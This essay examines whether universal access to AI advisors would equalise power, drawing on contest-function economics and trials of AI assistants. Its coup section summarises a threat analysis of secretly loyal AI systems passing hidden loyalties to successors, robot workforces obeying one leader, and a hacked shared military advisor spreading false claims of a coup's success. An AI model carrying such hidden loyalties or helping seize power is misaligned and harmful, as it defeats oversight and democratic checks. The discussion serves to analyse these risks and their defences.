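Rivals, customers and competition law limit a dominant company's power. Equal access to AI advice would remove a significant part of such a company's advantage, since a founder could get engineering, tax and marketing help that only large firms can pay for now. The large firm would keep its capital, customers and data. The Intelligence Curse predicts that data will matter more as analysis gets cheap, because an AI can only work with what its user can physically and legally give it. Price could also keep access unequal. An AI system that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company that wants to replace an employee, but most individuals couldn't afford it.

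Zuckerberg says that Meta's auction for extra computing will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a rich company can outbid a start-up with a better idea. Universal advice would probably make it easier to start a business, but it is much less clear that it would make it easier to beat an incumbent, and Zuckerberg offers only the thought experiment as support.

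Better advice helps in court and in the market because even the stronger side has to obey certain institutions. Someone who stages a coup is trying to capture or get around those institutions.

### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The AI they consider can do much more than advise. It surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, runs in millions of copies, and can control robots that replace soldiers.

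Coups without AI depend heavily on what people expect each other to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters win by convincing the armed forces that they have already won. A tenth of the army can be enough if it takes the key buildings and the radio station, because the other soldiers don't know whether anyone would join them in resisting. Even successful plotters need a country that works. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where discontent after a military coup was so widespread that the new rulers eventually handed power back.

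AI could remove both obstacles. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors, and wide access to advice bears very differently on each.

One such concentration of power is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, leak it or carry it out badly. A president could push for military robots that put his commands first, and the military could rush them into service during a war scare, before anyone has settled what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Citizens with good AI advisors might spot the danger in a procurement contract and campaign against it. Once the robots are in place, an advisor is of little use, because citizens don't give the orders. The Forethought report's remedies concern the robots themselves: no one person should command enough of them to stage a coup, and the military should buy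 them from several suppliers.

Another case is hidden loyalty. Suppose the head of a leading AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the army buys one. The public would struggle to notice, since such a system could behave perfectly until he called on it.

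Wide access might even make hidden loyalties more dangerous if everyone used the same advisor. In one of the report's scenarios, most military personnel rely on a single AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already settled. This is like seizing the radio station in Singh's account of coups, but the AI can also answer questions, and its users trust it.

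The best defences here are auditors who can inspect a model's internals and training data, and competition between developers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. This is a reason for an advice scheme to prefer several independently built advisors over a single one, even if it is slightly better.

Sharing helps directly with the remaining risk factor, exclusive access to decisive capabilities. The report argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over because others could keep it in check. But it predicts that access will narrow. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could leave very few frontier projects. Inside them, executives or officials could demand unrestricted versions for themselves, while AI replaced the employees who used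 to have access.

Advice could matter a great deal in what Davidson calls an executive coup, where an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example and describes such coups as long contests of manoeuvre. A president with the only superhuman strategist could find every loophole in the constitution and choose the best moment to declare an emergency. If the opposition, the courts and the press had an equally good strategist, they could anticipate much of this, but they would still need judges willing to rule against him and officials willing to obey the judges. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, for instance by helping a leader hide loyalties that nobody else has the skill to detect, so ending it gives some indirect protection against them.

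### Whom the coup report would share with

The Forethought report does not propose to give everyone everything. Its recommendations depend on the capability:

- Military capabilities should not be shared widely, but several government bodies should oversee how they are developed and used.
- Hacking capabilities should go first to those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military, and more widely after that.
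- AI research capabilities should go to employees from several teams, to auditors and to bodies such as AI safety institutes, so that no small group can build something the rest can't check.
- Strategy and general intellectual work should be public wherever possible. If that proves too risky, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. The suggested outsiders include all political parties, foreign governments, journalists and academics.

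If coups were the only danger, the paper argues, publishing all of it would be best. But terrorists and hostile states could also use some of it, especially the weapons research, so the paper proposes sharing it with several parties who watch each other, as a compromise between the two risks. It advises most strongly against letting only one actor have a dangerous capability. Even withholding the capability from everyone is safe only if no insider can get around the restrictions.

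Much of what a tenant, a union or an opposition party would ask a superhuman advisor involves strategy and general intellectual work, and the authors think sharing that widely is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their argument therefore supports universal access to advice on law, politics and organising, but counts against giving everyone an advisor that will also help design weapons. They add that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people have most of the computing power needed to use it to full effect.

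It is hard to say how much weight a designer should give these risks. When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up".

### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose their power without anyone seizing it. Ball argues that governments have always needed the cooperation of many people, as soldiers, police and officials, and as workers whose taxes pay for everything else. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres bring in the revenue, rulers no longer need to bargain with the public. Elections might continue but matter less and less.

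The Intelligence Curse makes a similar argument about incentives. Its name recalls the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals instead of taxes tend to become less accountable to their citizens. AI could make both governments and companies less accountable in any country, once they no longer need people's work. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gave the wider process its usual name. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a takeover at any point.

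Good advice might help people regain leverage through their work. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that developers should favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and lists advisors among the alternatives to fully autonomous agents. An advisor at least keeps its user involved. The essays predict that people working with AI will outperform AI alone for a period, probably some years, and recommend extending that period so that more people can build up skills, savings and a stake in the AI economy.

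Wide access could also help people act politically. Organising is slow and tedious, but AI could help hundreds of tenants agree on common demands, which carry more weight than hundreds of separate complaints. It could trace which companies lobbied for a bill and what they wanted changed, a job that takes a newsroom weeks. It could draft the lawsuit when an agency breaks its own rules, and before an election it could explain to each voter how the candidates' plans would affect her. None of this requires superhuman AI, but better advice would presumably make all of it more effective.

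Zuckerberg's version of the argument for wide access mostly leaves out collective organising. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals*, objects that Zuckerberg sees society as billions of separately empowered individuals. Giving each person a private advisor does not organise them into a trade union, although it might make one easier to start.

The pessimistic case is that these methods work only if people with power still have to respond to them. A strike works because production stops. Ghana's new rulers gave way because they needed the rest of society, but Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate. An AI advisor can tell workers how to run a strike, but the strike will have little force if their employer doesn't need them. Lawsuits and votes also fail if nobody enforces the result, a worry that Ball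 expresses with James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers". The government would have the same advice as well, and cheap AI labour to act on it. The Intelligence Curse warns that courts and legislatures may be far too slow to check an executive that uses AI, and argues that governments should speed them up.

I find the pessimistic case stronger for the long run and the hopeful one stronger for the next few years. Even The Intelligence Curse does not claim that making people more productive will protect them forever. Advice seems most valuable while people still have leverage they can use to win lasting gains, such as ownership shares, constitutional rights and limits on automated armies. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), written by someone who works on AI safety, argues that AI naturally drifts towards a few owners of very large data centres and that societies can choose otherwise,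 but it expresses doubt that they can reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

For a designer, the threats compare roughly as follows.

| Threat | What limits the stronger side today | What universal access to advice would change |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent with better lawyers | Judges, procedure, the merits of the case | Removes much of the gap in legal knowledge, but not in money or experience; the stronger side may adjust, for instance through rents |
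| An attacker who alone knows a security flaw | Other defenders, shared fixes, the police | Helps those who can install repairs; weak organisations stay exposed |
| A company that dominates its market | Rivals, customers, competition law | Makes entry easier; capital, data and computing still favour the incumbent |
| A leader with the only superhuman strategist | Opposition parties, courts, the press | Strong effect, as long as these institutions can still act |
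| A few people with the best AI for weapons or hacking | Oversight, rival projects | Public access is too dangerous; sharing with several trusted bodies is the better remedy |
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who can refuse | Little, except in campaigns before deployment |
| Hidden loyalties in AI systems | Audits, competing developers | Little; harmful if everyone depends on one compromised advisor |
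| Rulers who no longer need people's work or consent | Strikes, taxes, elections | Useful while people still have leverage, weak afterwards |

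## Whether equal advice gives equal power: the theory

Contest functions are formulas that turn resources into a chance of winning. They can be used to work out how much a landlord's money still matters once the tenant has the same superhuman advisor. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one to study rent-seeking, where people spend money to win a favour such as a licence or a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same mathematics applies to wars, strikes, election campaigns and lawsuits.

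### A landlord with 80 units and a tenant with 20

Suppose the landlord, A, can put 80 units of resources into a dispute, counting money and staff time together, and the tenant, B, can put in 20. Each side's strength is its resources multiplied by the quality of its advice, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

A's chance = (80 × A's advice) ÷ (80 × A's advice + 20 × B's advice)

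Let the quality of advice be 1 for someone without expert help, 5 with paid experts and 10 with a superhuman advisor. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who has which advice | Strength of A and B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has help | 80 and 20 | 80% |
| A has paid experts | 400 and 20 | 95.2% |
| Both have the superhuman advisor | 800 and 200 | 80% |
| Only A has the superhuman advisor | 800 and 20 | 97.6% |
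| Only B has it, and A has no help | 80 and 200 | 28.6% |
| Only B has it, and A keeps its paid experts | 400 and 200 | 66.7% |

Universal access helps the tenant a lot, raising her chance of winning from under 5% to 20%. But the landlord still wins four times out of five, the same as if nobody had any help, because the landlord still has more resources.

The landlord has four times the resources, so its odds of winning are 4 to 1 when both sides have equal advice, and 20 to 1 when its advice is five times as good. If both use the same advisor, the advisor's quality cancels out, whether it is 10 or 10,000. Multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number doesn't change their chances, which *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes as a basic property of Tullock's formula.

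The public advisor has to be as good as anything the landlord can buy. If its quality were only 3, the landlord would keep its experts and win 87% of the time. Once the advisor matches the best the landlord can buy, improving it further would give both sides better court papers but wouldn't make the tenant more likely to win.

Free advice also saves the landlord money. If its experts had cost another 20 units and it now spends those on the dispute, it has 100 units against the tenant's 20 and wins 83.3%. Giving the advisor only to the tenant, roughly as legal aid does with human lawyers, would do far more for equality. With an AI, though, that restriction would probably not last, because the landlord needs only one person with access to ask questions on its behalf.

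### More decisive contests

Tullock's formula also has an exponent, which is applied to each side's strength before the shares are calculated. The table uses 1. Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent as a measure of how little luck matters. Near zero, the result is almost entirely down to chance, and at very high values the stronger side always wins. De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call contests with an exponent of 1 or more "rich-rewarding".

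If both sides have the superhuman advisor and the exponent is 2, the strengths of 800 and 200 become 640,000 and 40,000, and the landlord wins 94.1%, almost as much as when only the landlord had experts. An exponent of about 2.2 would wipe out the tenant's gain.

Good advice would quite plausibly raise the exponent. Weaker parties often win because the stronger one makes a mistake, as when a landlord serves a notice wrongly. If the landlord's advisor catches every such mistake, the tenant loses some of her best chances.

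But a higher exponent helps whoever is ahead, even if that is the poorer side. Jia and colleagues discuss models of trials in which the party arguing for the truth gets more out of each unit of effort. In one of them, the judge starts with a belief about who is right, which acts as an extra weight, and updates it on the evidence from both sides. Suppose the tenant's case is so good that each unit of her strength counts five times. If both sides have the advisor, the landlord wins 44.4% of the time, and raising the exponent to 2 lowers that to 39%. More decisive courts would then help tenants with strong cases but hurt those who need luck to win.

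They would also be more expensive. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) works out how much two identical sides will spend if each does what is best for itself. By its result, each side in a dispute over $12,000 spends $1,500 if the exponent is 0.5 and $3,000 if it is 1. Each wins half the time in both cases, so the higher exponent leaves both sides poorer without changing the balance of power.

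### When advice replaces money and when it makes money more useful

So far, advice has multiplied each side's resources, but it might add to them instead. If the advisor is worth 100 units to each side, the landlord has 180 and the tenant 120, and the landlord's chance falls to 60%. An advisor worth 1,000 units would lower it to 51.4%. When advice adds to resources, a better advisor brings the two sides closer together, so it matters a great deal whether a particular kind of advice adds or multiplies.

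Economists call two things substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having one makes the other more useful. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, knowing which form to file by Thursday substitutes for money, because the tenant can now get for free what the landlord used to pay a lawyer for. Advice to commission an engineer's report on the heating, hire an accountant and appeal twice complements money, because both sides can get the advice but only the landlord can afford to follow it.

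Most real advice is a mixture. The advisor will probably suggest a cheaper plan to the tenant, and if that plan is nearly as good, the landlord's extra money gives little advantage. The danger is greatest where the best plans need things that advice can't supply, such as land, private data, skilled staff or large amounts of computing. Agents can replace staff time, but they also make money more useful, since it can pay for more copies of them.

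The evidence on companies is mixed. OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds signs that generative AI creates openings for smaller firms but also favours firms that already have stronger capabilities. These findings are descriptive and based on how exposed firms are to the technology, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Between countries, complements such as infrastructure may matter more. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would turn into lasting economic dominance. A post about the report, with the same title, discusses DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for building capable models cheaply. Such efficiency gains can close the gap in AI capability, but they don't necessarily close the gap in how much an economy uses AI. They certainly don't close the gap in infrastructure, so a government with the same AI advisor as its rival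 but a tenth of the data centres would still be behind.

### Ratio and difference

In Tullock's formula only the ratio between the two sides matters. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

A's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (A's strength − B's strength)))

The number k sets how much each unit of lead counts. To keep the numbers small, we can count resources in blocks of 20, so that the landlord has 4 and the tenant has 1. If k is 0.5, the landlord is ahead by 3 and wins 81.8%. If both sides then get an advisor that doubles their strength, the ratio is still 4 to 1, but the landlord is ahead by 6 and wins 95.3%, so equal advice has helped the stronger side.

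| | Advice multiplies both sides' strength equally | Advice adds the same amount to both |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | Chances stay the same | Gap narrows |
| Difference form | Gap widens | Chances stay the same |

The difference form is therefore less favourable to universal access in both cases. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information and weapons that keep working. He thought the difference form suited conflicts with hiding places, poor information, and winners who get tired or distracted, and he expected it to suit lawsuits and political campaigns too. A side that makes no effort loses everything in the ratio form but keeps something in the difference form, because the winner still has to find and collect what it has won. An eviction case that the tenant ignores is closer to the ratio form, at least if the court rules against her by default.

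A superhuman advisor might move contests towards the ratio form, since it would leave the stronger side less ignorant and less distracted. This is speculative, and there is little data to test it. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for armed conflict, and Jia and colleagues later described serious difficulties in estimating them. It is also uncertain which formula describes an eviction court.

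Hirshleifer's version also allows for peace, which is impossible in the ratio form because even a tiny effort wins the whole prize against an opponent who makes none. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04. A first unit of effort then raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the effort spent, so neither side has a reason to start. An advisor that doubles the effect of everyone's effort raises the gain to 2. Two neighbours who had left a boundary dispute alone might then both start fighting over it.

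### Advice as a new move

Advice can also show someone a new option. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, studies this by adding a move, Dynamite, to the children's game. If Dynamite beats everything and only one player has it, that player wins every round. If both have it, every round is a draw, so on average neither does better than before. This agrees with the ratio form, although the game has changed completely.

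The result is more surprising if Dynamite beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. A player who alone has this move goes from a 50% chance of winning to only 55.6% (counting a draw as half a win). The opponent guards against it by playing scissors four times in nine instead of three times in nine, and the player with Dynamite responds by playing rock more often. In a larger game, Lohn finds a case where a player whose Dynamite beats two moves does better than an opponent whose Dynamite beats three, because those two moves are the ones that matter.

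So having the only superhuman advisor may be worth much less than the 97.6% in the landlord's case suggests, if ordinary people can find counters to its best ideas. This seems fairly likely in a court with strict rules, but much less likely in hacking or military strategy, where the other side may not know how it was attacked.

### When each side chooses how hard to fight

The example with 80 and 20 assumes that both sides spend everything they have, but a company with several thousand flats won't spend its whole budget on one tenant. Suppose instead that both can afford as much as they want to spend, and that the flat is worth the same to each. With an exponent of 1, they will spend the same amount, because otherwise an extra dollar would be worth more to one than to the other. Their chances then depend only on the quality of their advice. The landlord wins 83.3% of the time if it alone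 has experts, and 50% once both have the superhuman advisor.

This is the best theoretical case for universal access, and it is probably realistic for many small disputes. It fails if the tenant runs out of money before spending as much as she would like, or if the landlord cares more about the result. If losing would set a precedent that costs the landlord four times what the flat is worth to the tenant, the landlord will spend four times as much and again win 80% of the time.

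Even large differences in wealth can matter less than they seem to. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over everything the two produce. The poorer side has less to lose from neglecting production, so it spends a larger share of its resources on fighting. Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". With an exponent of 1, both sides spend the same amount on fighting as long as the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources.

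The gap between 80 and 20 is too wide for full equality. The tenant would put all 20 units into the fight, the landlord would put in about 25 and keep the rest for its business, and the landlord would win 55% of the time. An exponent of 2 raises this to 70%, and the landlord gets more than the 80% it started with only once the exponent is a little above 3. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise report that poorer contenders often gain ground, and that the richer side does so only when conflict is decisive enough. Even if everyone has superhuman advice, its most worrying effect may therefore be that it removes luck from conflicts.

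### Shared information can leave everyone worse off

Someone who makes a decision on her own can't lose by having more information, provided she uses it sensibly, because she can always ignore it. This is no longer true when other people also have the information and respond to it.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community with a 60% chance that everyone will have 200 units of corn next year and a 40% chance that everyone will have only 80. People can buy and sell claims that pay out in one case or the other. A person who secretly knows which case is coming can sell the worthless claims and buy the good ones at the old prices. This raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, entirely at her neighbours' expense. If everyone finds out at once, prices adjust immediately, nobody can profit from trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

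This supports universal access, which removes a source of profit that helped nobody else. But Hirshleifer also found that people who dislike risk would pay an outsider to keep the news from everyone until they have traded, because they can't insure against a loss once everyone knows who will suffer it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a harvest worth 100, and a flood will destroy exactly one of them, with equal probability. If they sign an agreement to share what is left, each is certain to have 50. But before they sign, a superhuman advisor tells them both that the flood will hit Ana's farm. Ben then refuses to sign, so he ends up with 100 and Ana with nothing. Before they knew whose farm it would be, both preferred a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they value money by its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk, each would have given up as much as 25 of their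 50 to stop the advisor from telling them.

Neither can solve the problem by refusing to ask. If only Ana asks, she will want to share only when her own farm is in danger. Ben can work this out and will turn her down.

The forecast does no harm once the farmers have signed. It can also help if they can use it to reduce the flood damage. If a warning lets the unlucky farmer save 60 of the 100, both are better off with the warning than with the insurance, even judged before they know whose farm is at risk. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that public information is valuable when people can use it to change what they produce. A scheme's designers therefore have more reason to worry about advice that predicts who will fall ill or lose a job than about advice on how to prevent it.

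Shared forecasts can also prevent conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the usual explanation for open fighting is that the two sides know different things or misjudge each other. If the landlord and the tenant get the same honest estimate of their chances, they have one less reason to go to court.

### Settlements, coalitions and thresholds

People in a dispute often settle, and the cost of a trial can then matter more than the odds of winning it. Suppose $12,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $3,000. When only the landlord has experts, the tenant has just under a 5% chance of winning, worth about $570, so she gives in. The advisor raises her chance to 20%, worth $2,400, but that is less than the trial would cost her, so she still gives in. If the advisor also cuts the cost of a trial to almost nothing, her threat to fight becomes believable, and the landlord has to offer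 about $2,400 to avoid a trial.

On the other hand, cheaper trials leave both sides with less to save by settling. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, found in a laboratory experiment that many people compromised even when conflict would have paid them more. An advisor that maximises its user's expected winnings would talk some of these people out of compromising. Long planning horizons may also make conflict more likely. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that someone who cares enough about the future may choose to fight now, because a victory weakens the opponent for years while a settlement has to be renegotiated repeatedly.

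Coalitions can reverse the balance. Suppose a landlord has 80 units and five tenants have 20 each, all with the same advisor. If the landlord has to divide its units among five cases, it has 16 for each and wins 44.4% of them. But legal work is often reusable. If one set of arguments serves in all five cases, the landlord in effect has 80 units in each, and each tenant is back to a 20% chance. The tenants could bring the landlord's chance down to 44.4% again by pooling their 100 units in a joint case. The advisor can help them organise this, but it can also tell the landlord which tenant would accept a private deal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe, even though the members then have to argue over how to divide what they win.

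A smooth formula also leaves out thresholds. If an expert report would decide the case but costs 30 units, the tenant with 20 can't buy it, even if the advisor explains clearly why she should. Elections have thresholds too. Military theorists and economists use Colonel Blotto games to study contests on many fronts. Two players divide fixed budgets among the fronts, and the higher bid wins each one. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) applies these games to election campaigns and computer security.

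Suppose two parties with budgets of 80 and 20 compete for ten districts. If the richer party spreads its money evenly, it spends 8 in each district, and the poorer party can win two by spending 10 in each. Those two seats are valuable in a parliament that shares power, but not in one where the majority decides everything. The poorer party must choose its districts unpredictably, because the richer one could easily outbid it in any district. A good advisor would tell both parties to randomise their spending, and they can safely share an advisor here as long as it keeps each side's plans private.

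Finally, most relations between people aren't contests over a fixed prize. Landlords need tenants, and companies need customers and staff. In *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), participants played a game in which they could challenge a rival or leave things as they were. They issued the fewest challenges when economic prospects were improving and the most when prospects were getting worse. If universal advice makes most people richer, they may have fewer reasons to fight, even if the rich keep their lead.

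But a side that becomes more productive can lose power. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of production and fighting, if one of two sides with equal resources becomes four times as productive as the other, its chance of winning the contested goods falls from one half to one third, because it gives up more output for every hour it spends fighting. This result holds only if no law protects what people produce. A start-up that uses the advisor to build something valuable needs courts that will stop a larger rival from taking it.

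## What happens when unequal people get the same AI advisor

In contest functions, equal advice boosts both sides equally, but people differ in how much they gain from the same advice. Across several trials that gave everyone in the treated group the same AI system, weaker participants caught up in some and fell further behind in others. Broadly, weaker participants gained most when the AI could more or less write the answer for them, and gained least, or even did worse, when they had to choose among its suggestions and carry them out.

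Many of these trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

### Work that the AI can mostly do

Early workplace studies suggested that AI narrows the gaps between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. In the 2023 working paper version, novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly changed. In a 2023 experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, Noy and Zhang gave some of them access to ChatGPT. The quality of that group's work rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, and those who started out weaker gained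 more (summarised in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026).

The people in these studies were fairly similar, since they all had the same job or at least a degree. Cruces and colleagues recruited a wider range of people: 1,174 adults in Argentina, some with little or no education after high school and others who had completed at least half of a further degree. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, the more educated group's replies scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139.

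Less skilled people gain more from the AI mainly because they have more room to improve. Someone who struggles to write a clear business email can rely on the AI for nearly all of that skill, while someone who already writes well has less to gain. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put little effort into the task.

All participants then answered follow-up questions without AI, including one about the root cause of the problem. The less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.2 standard deviations behind the more educated users. If a host withdrew the advisor, much of the old gap would probably return.

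A newer trial found that an AI assistant can make the best customer-service workers worse. For *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave an assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired staff for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and staff could send, edit or ignore both. Among the fifth of staff with the lowest past ratings, access raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. Staff handle several chats at once, and the top group seems to have used the time saved to switch to other customers, leaving the first one waiting.

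The gain for the weakest staff may be overstated. It is as large as their entire improvement over the period, which would mean equally weak staff without the assistant did not improve at all. That would be surprising for new employees, some of whom must have ranked low through bad luck. In the earlier study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality among the most skilled, which gives some support to the decline at the top.

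Other studies have found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the experienced ones got most of the benefit. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reconciles the results by the type of task, with less skilled people gaining most on well-defined tasks and more skilled people tending to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Fighting an eviction involves both well-defined tasks, such as filling in the court's form, and open-ended ones, such as deciding whether to settle.

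### Advice that people have to act on

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports the trial closest to a real advisor, which took place in Kenya in 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and clothes shops. They randomly gave 322 of them a business advisor built on GPT-4, which the owners could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others got a standard business guide. The advisor answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner decided whether to act on them.

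On average, the advisor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published version of the study reports that the advisor made owners who started below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those who started above the median may have done over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, since a gain that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The difference between the two groups is fairly solid, though, and remains after correcting for testing several outcomes.

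Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker owners asked about harder problems, but they dropped that explanation after further analysis. They now think the two groups followed different advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. Weaker owners more often picked generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising, which can easily cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners made changes that suited their business. One planned for backup power during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

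Money could also be part of the explanation. Any owner can cut prices immediately, but backup power requires cash up front, and a business that earns very little can't afford many failed experiments. Before the trial, one owner in twenty made $15 a month or less, and one in twenty made more than $340. The trial split owners by business performance, so it can't cleanly separate good judgement from having money. Judgement probably matters independently, because advertising also costs money and the weaker owners chose it anyway.

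A much better advisor could remove part of this problem. The gap arose because the suggestions varied in quality and GPT-4 had only the information that owners typed into WhatsApp. If every suggestion were good for that particular shop, the owner's choice among them would matter less. Similarly, a tenant with broken heating needs to know whether withholding rent is safe in her case, and a list of five things that tenants sometimes do could leave her worse off than no list. But better advice would not pay for the generator, and it could widen the gap if the best plan for most shops were expensive.

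### Tutors, and students who don't use them

Two large school trials reported results in 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms built about half their lessons around Google's AI tutor, with two students to a device. Their students' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with those in the other classrooms. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the students' tests.

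Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student was ahead at the start. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained only 0.06. Google and Fab AI write that new educational technology often widens gaps like this, and that more accurate or more personalised AI won't automatically close them. They suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold the weaker students back.

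This result and the Argentine one seem to conflict because the two trials measured different things. In Argentina, participants could use the AI to help write the answers they were scored on. In Sierra Leone, students had to learn from the AI and then take a test. Someone who reads poorly can send an email that an AI wrote, but will struggle to learn fractions from written explanations.

The Tennessee trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed students in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools over two years. Some grades used Khan Academy's online exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and others continued with their usual lessons. The students who had the tutor didn't use it much, and they gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a school year, roughly what earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

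Almost every student (96%) tried the tutor, which was free, one click away and available during compulsory lessons. But the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised. Students usually didn't ask it about their mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. From January 2026 the chat window opened automatically, but this made no detectable difference. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes another programme in which students averaged two to five minutes a week with an AI tutor instead of the planned hour.

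Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between students who started out stronger and those who started out weaker. But all their students were in remedial classes, and the data could have revealed only a large difference. They cite other research in which advantaged families took more than their share of optional educational resources. A scheme that only puts a free advisor online could have the same problem.

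Weaker performers do not always use AI less. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated staff used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the highest-rated. Suggestions appeared while staff worked, and they could send one with a single click. The Tennessee students, however, had to notice that they were confused and put the confusion into words. Many tenants who never answer an eviction notice are in a similar position to those students, so an advisor that waits for questions is likely to miss the people who would gain the most from it.

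### Machine fluency

With an agent, the user also has to explain what she wants well enough for it to act without her. Imas, Lee and Misra call this skill "machine fluency" in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). In their experimental market, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them as buyers or sellers. They compared the results with those of people negotiating in person.

The agents did not make everyone equally good at bargaining. Results varied at least as much as they did between humans. Imas and colleagues matched each agent with many counterparts and traced much of the variation to the person who had written the agent's instructions. The writer mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, even though the agent had no access to either. Some of these patterns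 were the reverse of those between human negotiators, so agents can shift advantages to different people as well as preserve existing ones.

People probably have a lot to learn about writing such instructions. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from over 40 countries each designed a prompt for a negotiating agent. In more than 180,000 negotiations, some classic principles of human bargaining still worked, as did new tactics that only make sense between AI agents. A company that negotiates thousands of leases can test its prompt on the first hundred and improve it, while a tenant may negotiate only once every few years.

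Fluency should matter less for an advisor, because the user sees each answer before acting and can correct a misunderstanding. In Kenya, weaker and stronger owners asked about similar things, so skill at asking doesn't seem to have caused the difference. It did play some role in Argentina, where, according to the chat logs, more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the AI better. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to become less important as people become able to give agents complex goals in ordinary language. A good agent could also interview its user first. It would still have to find out what a tenant wants most, such as staying in the flat or leaving without debts, and she may not have decided.

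### Sellers, customers and people in disputes

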